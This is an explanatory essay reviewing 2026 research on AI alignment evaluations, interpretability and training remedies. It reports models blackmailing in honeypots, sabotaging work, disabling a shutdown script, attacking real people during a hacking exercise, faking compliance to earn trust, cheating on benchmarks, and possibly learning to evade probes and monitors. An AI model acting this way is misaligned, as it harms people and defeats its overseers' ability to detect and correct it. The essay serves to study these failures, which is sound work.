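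Many models probably misunderstood the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that thinks a warning is a trick has a reason to ignore it. The study matched test and real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Still, its results make it hard to correct for evaluation awareness by simply assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use. Evaluators would need to know what each model thought the test was for.

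An incident in July 2026 is also a strong argument against dismissing misbehaviour in a test as the model only playing along. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its hacking safeguards disabled and access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

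Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. AISI now advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

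Tests would be an imperfect guide even if models never noticed they were being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Customers will use a model with tools and for jobs that no evaluator thought of.

Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in 3,000 independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. Even if the trials matched real use perfectly, a model used a million times a day could still behave that way up to about a thousand times a day.

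### Better tests, and tests of the auditors

The most obvious reply is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates any tool responses. Anthropic has given its automated auditor some of the resources used in real deployments, and measures how hard it is to tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. More realism should help, but evaluators have to keep working at it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a new generation of models may easily recognise that an environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation, for instance by noticing inconsistencies in the simulated tools. Another approach is to alter a model's internals to reduce its awareness of the test, but this raises problems of its own.

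It also helps to combine kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models, monitors their behaviour in training and real use, and gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors can change a scenario, watch the response and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records. Fixed tests can help people choose between models even when the absolute scores are wrong. In the study of warnings, the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Outsiders can copy the fixed tests and much of the auditing, but they need the company's help to see what happens in training and internal use.

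Combined evidence can support fairly strong conclusions. Mallen, for example, thinks there is now good evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. That is a much narrower claim than that they are safe, but a few years ago it would have been hard to support with anything except argument.

Another option is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this at Anthropic. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other models had no such training. An automated auditor put all five through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real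 audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and had usually flagged them in its notes on individual transcripts, but those examples didn't show up in its overall summaries and average scores. One reason is that even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the results noisy. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An evaluator who publishes only averages could miss a saboteur for the same reason.

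This was an in-house audit, and an outsider might have found it harder. The saboteurs behaved much like the harmless models on most work unrelated to Anthropic, so an auditor needed to know roughly what the company's internal tasks look like. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did, and a model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Other researchers are planting a wider range of faults in models. Anthropic's AuditBench has 56 models with hidden behaviours, and AISI has run a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

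The Anthropic study also contains a small example of the evaluation-awareness problem. In one scenario, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. Before refusing, the saboteur reasoned that this might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. Bowman could read that reasoning, but an evaluator who saw only the saboteur's actions would have recorded a correct refusal.

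## Should interpretability be used to understand models or to change them?

Interpretability researchers try both to understand models and to change them. They can't fully separate the two, because the best way to test an explanation of a model's internals is to alter them and see what happens. It is harder to decide whether developers should also use internal signals in training. Doing so might correct a fault while the model is still learning it, but it might instead leave the fault in place and make it harder to detect.

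Evaluators have a practical reason to care, because a model that suspects a test doesn't always say so in its written reasoning.

### How researchers test a claim about a model's internals

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these and look for a pattern that accompanies some concept or behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of a model with three neurons, the units that produce activations. If the neurons average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes text about cats, those numbers define a direction that may represent cats. A linear probe is a simple detector that measures how far new activations point in such a direction.

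A probe on its own finds only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Similarly, if researchers train a probe for dishonesty on examples that come mostly from fiction, it may detect fiction instead.

The next step is to predict what the pattern does, alter it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando did this while studying why models make up facts. They found internal features that seemed to track whether the model had information about the person or thing in question. If these features affected whether the model answered, changing them should change when it answered. As predicted, the model either made up answers where it would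 otherwise have said "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions, depending on the change.

Even someone who only wants to understand a model has to alter it, much as Hacking's physicists learned about electrons by manipulating them. Sharkey and colleagues build this into their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

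These experiments can still mislead. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a component can look unimportant when it isn't. Altering activations can have side effects unrelated to the hypothesis. A feature may also reliably accompany a behaviour without having much influence on it. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model.

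### From complete explanations to useful ones

Interpretability research originally aimed to understand models completely. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* set out to reverse engineer language models into computer programs that people could read. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: break the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test the answers.

A complete explanation of how a model works could predict its behavior in situations nobody has tried, which testing from outside can't do. It might even rule out hidden deception. Guesses about how a model works are unreliable because models sometimes use methods that people wouldn't think of. For example, researchers worked out only afterwards that one small model had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

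The first step turned out to be very hard because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

Researchers tried to unpack models' activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activations *a* as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary: *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a single meaning.

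Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on this technique. The team improved the standard scores, which measure how closely the features reproduce the original activations and how few features are needed. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, because better scores didn't show whether the technique was useful for anything.

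In the second of its *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The results on practical tasks had been mostly disappointing. The team had expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. The features were also poor at removing specific knowledge from a model. They were more useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, and helped uncover a model's hidden goal and signs that a model was planning ahead.

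Others had similar trouble. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might activate on any faintly religious text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced a broader change of approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team says researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety and find a "proxy task", a test they can run on today's models to measure progress on that problem. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve studying a model's internals.

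Its work on shutdown is a good example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had predicted the effect of this change and tested it without examining the model's activations.

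A weakness of the pragmatic approach is that researchers can get good at the proxy task without solving the problem behind it. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly plan to lie, but miss a model that deceives people without openly planning to. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger. It doesn't want everyone to abandon reverse engineering, but it thinks most additional researchers would achieve more with the pragmatic approach. It also thinks researchers doing ambitious work should have to demonstrate its value on real tasks.

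Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has had success with a looser method. According to Google DeepMind, the team explores whatever looks interesting and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check. One project began with only the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found an internal direction that seemed to represent this character. They asked only afterwards whether holding it at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. They might never have found the direction if they had started with a proxy task.

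Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can rely on unplanned exploration partly because it is among the first to look inside each new Claude model and can see private training records, which give it a good chance of finding something important. Unplanned exploration is harder to justify for researchers without that access. Google DeepMind aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

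### The hidden result in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The pragmatists' favourite example comes from Lindsey's team. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%, which was better than expected. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, and Google DeepMind says the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

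To find out how much this mattered, Lindsey's team looked for the internal signs of recognising a test. The team recorded the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one indicating that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. The difference between them gave a "steering vector", *v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real user). The team then reran the same alignment tests while subtracting this vector from the model's activations, which weakened the internal signs of a test. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

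A single pair of prompts produced the best vector. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had hoped would find cleaner representations of such concepts, did no better. Google DeepMind doesn't count the result as an advance in understanding, because the researchers still had only a vague idea of what was happening inside the model.

The experiment is strong evidence that Anthropic couldn't take the 0% at face value, because an internal change aimed at the model's awareness of the test was enough to produce misbehavior in those scenarios. The experiment required access to the model's activations.

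The tests were built to provoke bad behaviour and most users' requests are nothing like them, so Sonnet 4.5 didn't necessarily misbehave 8% of the time in real use. The steering also only partly suppressed the awareness, so the rate in those scenarios might have been higher if the awareness had been fully suppressed. It could also have been lower, because the vector may have changed something else, such as how carefully the model thought about ethics. Comparing the vector with random ones of the same size can show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but can't rule out every side effect.

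Some of the other vectors that the team tried completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet didn't make it blackmail anyone. These vectors may have removed the remarks but left the awareness, or they may have removed both, and the vector that produced blackmail did so for another reason. Researchers have to choose the vector that best suppresses the awareness and accept whatever rate of misbehaviour they find, because choosing the one that causes the most misbehaviour would guarantee an alarming result.

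Models do not always behave worse when they stop suspecting a test, and the OpenAI study of warnings found the opposite. Google DeepMind says that Anthropic's evaluation broke and interpretability fixed it. That seems a bit generous, because the researchers showed that a result was misleading and replaced it with one that was better but still uncertain.

### Are neurons readable after all?

The ambitious programme gained support on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped to create the view he was disputing. He worked on the early research into neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, and in 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old language model.

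Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, and other neurons look messy because they come to detect related patterns during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

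If this is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second network to untangle it. It would also support the old ambition if, as Cammarata thinks, understanding one neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand. Explaining a whole network may then be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most for safety, though the pragmatists expect the opposite.

Some people were extremely enthusiastic. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. His essay in Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, describes a future where developers can turn off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive and monitor the rest in real time, though it also warns that Cammarata could be wrong. Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic. Nanda called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update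 to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the change because, as thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, sampled 500 neurons at random, and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. That is still a huge increase, and because the model is the same, most of it must come from better tools or a more generous definition. Cammarata says the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations.

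Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more rigorously in a companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model seems to depend mainly on the strongest activations, which are also the easiest to explain.

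They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. That is better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description should fail to restore what the neuron did. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

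A group called inneratom then checked whether the result holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group hasn't yet tested the claim that 90% have one main job.

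Each neuron could be easy to describe while the model's behaviour remained hard to explain, because so many neurons contribute to every word. Nanda worries that a neuron that may look harmless, such as one that detects pointed objects, could also contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another neuron. Goodfire has good evidence that neurons are a more useful place to start than most researchers thought, but it hasn't shown that a list of readable neurons could rule out a hidden plan.

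### What Anthropic wants from interpretability now

Anthropic has moved closer to the pragmatic position. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update appeared on 3 December, after both Goodfire papers.

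One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations and can catch misbehaviour that never appears in what a model writes.

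After an incident, the company also needs to explain what went wrong. When a model attacks real people during a hacking exercise, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's, it matters whether the model believed they were simulated. The model's own account of this isn't reliable, and its internals may provide better evidence.

Alignment training also often generalises poorly. Lindsey says that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team hopes to learn what training teaches a model so that it can predict the effects on later behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think, but now at several levels of detail instead of mainly trying to break networks into their smallest parts.

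These priorities make it harder to separate understanding models from changing them. If researchers trace a fault to its cause, somebody at Anthropic will presumably try to remove the cause. But removing the cause is different from using the output of an internal monitor as a training signal.

### Training on internal signals

Goodfire wants to go further and use internal signals to correct a model during training. The model would still learn from data, but with more guidance than a score for its final answer. Goodfire's *intentional design* explains that researchers wouldn't write the network by hand or fill it with human rules of thumb.

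The main objection to training a model against a probe is that the model may learn to evade it. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model could become honest, or it could keep deceiving people but represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Training will tend to find whichever solution is easier. The probe's readings will improve either way, so in the worst case the model is still deceptive and developers can no longer use the probe to detect it.

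The same problem applies to visible reasoning. Penalizing a model for thinking about cheating may stop it from writing those thoughts down without stopping the cheating. This is why METR was glad that OpenAI hadn't trained against the chain of thought. The vectors that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's remarks about tests didn't produce blackmail, which suggests that what a model writes can change without a change in what it does, although these vectors were applied temporarily during testing, not training. The danger probably grows as models rely less on written reasoning, because a model can then leave out the incriminating parts without becoming much worse at its task.

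Developers can create this pressure by accident. If they keep adjusting and restarting training until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may select a model that evades the monitor, even though they never used the monitor as a reward. This pressure should be much weaker than that of a penalty applied throughout training, since a company makes relatively few such choices.

Supporters of training on internals reply that some versions are less risky. According to a summary of an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, developers can use frozen probes, which don't change during training, to train a model to make up fewer facts without the model learning to evade the probes. This is thin evidence, and freezing a probe isn't enough to protect it. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, those activations can still shift until the probe stops working. It is safer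 to run the model's text through a frozen copy of the original network and have the probe read the copy's activations. Training might still lead the model to write text that fools the probe, but it can't change how the copy processes that text.

Another method does not reward the model for a low reading. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whose project Nanda's team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson without changing its training data. They identified the internal directions that represented the unwanted concept and removed them from the activations during training, so the model had to learn the task without them. Google DeepMind says this can prevent emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. The method creates less incentive for the model to disguise the concept, but the model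 may still learn the same lesson through directions the researchers failed to identify.

Goodfire's proposal to reserve some interpretability techniques for testing would help if those techniques fail for different reasons than the techniques used in training. They may not, because they all examine the same network. If training changes how the network represents deception, a probe that the developers never trained against may no longer detect it.

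The best protection is to check the model's behaviour without relying on its internals. Developers can compare a model's factual claims with reliable sources, so they should notice if training has made the probe miss errors instead of removing them. They have no such check for a hidden goal, and an internal signal may be the only evidence that it exists. Training on internals is therefore much easier to defend as a way to reduce invented facts than as a way to remove deception.

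## What do researchers learn, and lose, when they change how a model is trained?

Training a model against a probe or a behavioural test can make that probe or test unreliable. Researchers still have good reason to experiment with training, because watching a finished model seldom reveals which part of its training caused a fault and can't show whether an untried remedy would work. Anthropic saw both the benefit and the danger when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests.

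### Finding the cause

Anthropic's audit of Claude 4 found the behaviour but didn't explain it. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The training that made the models good at coding and other tasks might have caused it as a side effect. Or the alignment training might have failed to cover some situations, leaving the models to fall back on what they had picked up in pretraining, including a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

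All three explanations fitted the audit's findings, so the team ran experiments to choose between them. The main subjects, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data. The team mainly measured the models' average rate of misbehaviour across three "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. The unethical option was blackmail in one scenario, sabotaging research in another, and framing somebody for a crime in the third.

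In one experiment that needed no training, researchers gave the AI in the sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. This suggests that alignment training had linked good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model partly stopped playing that character when the prompt read like the start of a story.

The other experiments changed the training. Better alignment data reduced the misbehaviour. So did training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, even when all later training stayed the same. Further reinforcement learning also improved the models' behaviour. These results led the team to attribute the misbehaviour to the gap. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that alignment training hadn't been rewarding blackmail. It is weaker evidence that coding and task training didn't contribute, because that run used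 only exercises meant to make models harmless.

### Training on cases like the test

The team first tried training the model on situations like the ones where it had failed. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

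The researchers then had Claude write the responses under extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. These responses explained the ethics of the situation instead of merely ignoring the bad option, and training on them worked much better.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Misbehaviour in the three honeypots |
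| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times the data | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the test-like scenarios nearly eliminated misbehavior in the honeypots but brought no improvement in the held-out audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The company saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on these scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which hadn't trained on them. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

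### Training on advice, documents and stories

In the advice data, the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma, and Claude gave advice. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but says the grid's operators and leaders should set the limit.

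A model trained on three million tokens of such conversations did as well in the honeypots as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also outperformed the other experimental models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, although nothing in its new training closely resembled a honeypot.

The quality of the explanations in training examples seems to matter at least as much as whether the situations differ from the test. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewrite (the last row of the table), the advice data barely helped and did worse than plain examples of correct actions in test-like scenarios.

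The team also trained base models on documents Claude had written about the constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It mixed these with fictional stories about AIs that behave well and have what the researchers call good mental health, such as being able to set boundaries and stay calm. None of the stories targeted the honeypots. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with little other alignment training.

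Training on the documents taught the model the constitution better than training on chats with the same content. The researchers suspect that a model treats documents as a source of facts, whereas chats about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises also sped up improvement in the honeypots a little, even though the model had no use for the tools in those exercises.

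Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories need emotionally healthy characters or would work with any AI character who is ethical and kind. After training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they hadn't fully taken on the character. The team doesn't think any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

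### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

A team led by Chloe Li, in a research programme run by Anthropic, added a stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes the method, called Model Spec Midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. In the added stage, the model is trained on made-up memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Researchers then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want.

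An experiment on stated preferences shows why the order of training matters. Researchers first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a set of preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. An observer who asked both copies only about cheese could easily have missed the difference.

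The main safety experiment used scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resort to blackmail, espionage or data theft. The team compared its method with OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. However, the comparison used only supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | No alignment method | Deliberative Alignment | Model Spec Midtraining |
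| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Model Spec Midtraining removed more misbehaviour than the older method on both models, but by very different margins. The older method removed most of the misbehaviour on Qwen3-32B but less than a third on Qwen2.5-32B. Model Spec Midtraining also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results.

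The team then varied the spec. Specs that explained their rules worked better than bare lists of rules, which models sometimes twisted to justify doing harm. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule required it to prevent. Vague principles such as "behave like an ethical human" also did worse than concrete guidance. As The Decoder notes, the study covered only one form of misalignment and didn't test whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's results suggest it might, at least when the reinforcement learning is also designed to encourage good behaviour.

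### What a pass means after training

Kutasov and colleagues worry about losing a reliable test because that loss can leave a developer worse off even if the training helped a little.

Suppose a developer could produce many models with the same training recipe. Let *p* be the share of them that are misaligned, *b* the chance that a misaligned model passes the alignment test, and *s* the chance that an aligned model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed is

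P(misaligned given pass) = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose 20% of the models are misaligned, and the test fails 80% of those but also 5% of the aligned models, so *b* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.95. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are misaligned, and 40 of those pass. Of the 800 aligned models, 760 pass. In total, 800 models pass, and 40 of them, or 5%, are misaligned.

| Invented case | *p* | *b* | *s* | Models that pass | Passing models that are misaligned |
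| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 80% | 5% |
| Trained on the test | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 17.7% |
| Real improvement, test left intact | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 92% | 0.9% |

Training on the test makes slightly fewer models misaligned, but nearly all the misaligned models now pass. A model that passes is therefore more than three times as likely to be misaligned as before. This recipe also has the highest pass rate of the three, so a developer who chose by test score would pick it over the one that actually worked.

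Nobody knows *b*, because measuring it requires models that researchers already know are misaligned. Experiments with planted faults, like Anthropic's three saboteurs, give a rough estimate of *b* if natural faults resemble planted ones.

A developer that shouldn't train on a good test can still use it to reject bad models. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer than training on it. Someone looking for a French speaker can stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence. If they instead put up a poster offering £1 million to the first person to say the sentence in French, people who don't speak French will look it up. In the essay's example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model and the test is right 90% of the time. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has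 a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays at about 10%.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that training on a test can still be the better choice if it makes enough models aligned to compensate for the weaker test. In the invented example above, training on the test would have to cut the share of misaligned models from 20% to about 5% to break even. That might happen if a developer trained on the test early, while the model's values could still change and before it could fake a pass.

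The reply also questions whether developers can afford to keep discarding models, since a training run may cost billions of dollars. The ideas for training them aren't independent either. Much the same people came up with all of them, so if nine fail, the tenth is probably worse than it looked at the start. I think discarding models that fail is still the safer default when nobody can replace the test, but a developer with a budget for only one run can't depend on it.

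### An automated search for remedies

AI can now try fixes for a model's faults much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, one at a time. These included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

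Chen and colleagues used three layers of tests. For each fault, the agents saw their scores on three to five public benchmarks, but not the questions. The researchers used another benchmark, hidden from the agents, to choose among the leading methods. They then checked the chosen method with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The Petri results were the cleanest evidence because nobody had used them to choose anything.

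Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents could see. The top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and in almost all the Petri audits. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise, much as Anthropic had found with the honeypots.

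The remedies made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. These methods still passed the study's capability check because its samples were too small to rule out chance.

The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was lopsided. The researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results, while each figure for the agents was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result mainly as evidence that agents can try far more ideas than people can.

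Some agents cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent ran the same method again and hoped to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three. In other attempts, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed proposals, but none of these reached the top three.

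In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents in this run were trying to raise the Petri score, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which rules out some of the worst ways to raise the score. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, but nobody has tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

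### Faults that a remedy hides

A remedy can also remove a fault on standard tests but leave it in place elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes. When the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

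The team got similar results with insecure code. Even when such code made up 90% of the training mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 25% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations could also pass the standard test but fail when the prompt contained something that looked like code.

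Dubiński and colleagues knew what to look for because they had written the training data. An outside evaluator would have little reason to ask a chatbot about fishing. The training records that Apollo's team is due to see at OpenAI could therefore help them decide where to look for faults, besides showing what the company rewarded. The remedies still made misbehaviour less common, even when the trigger was present.

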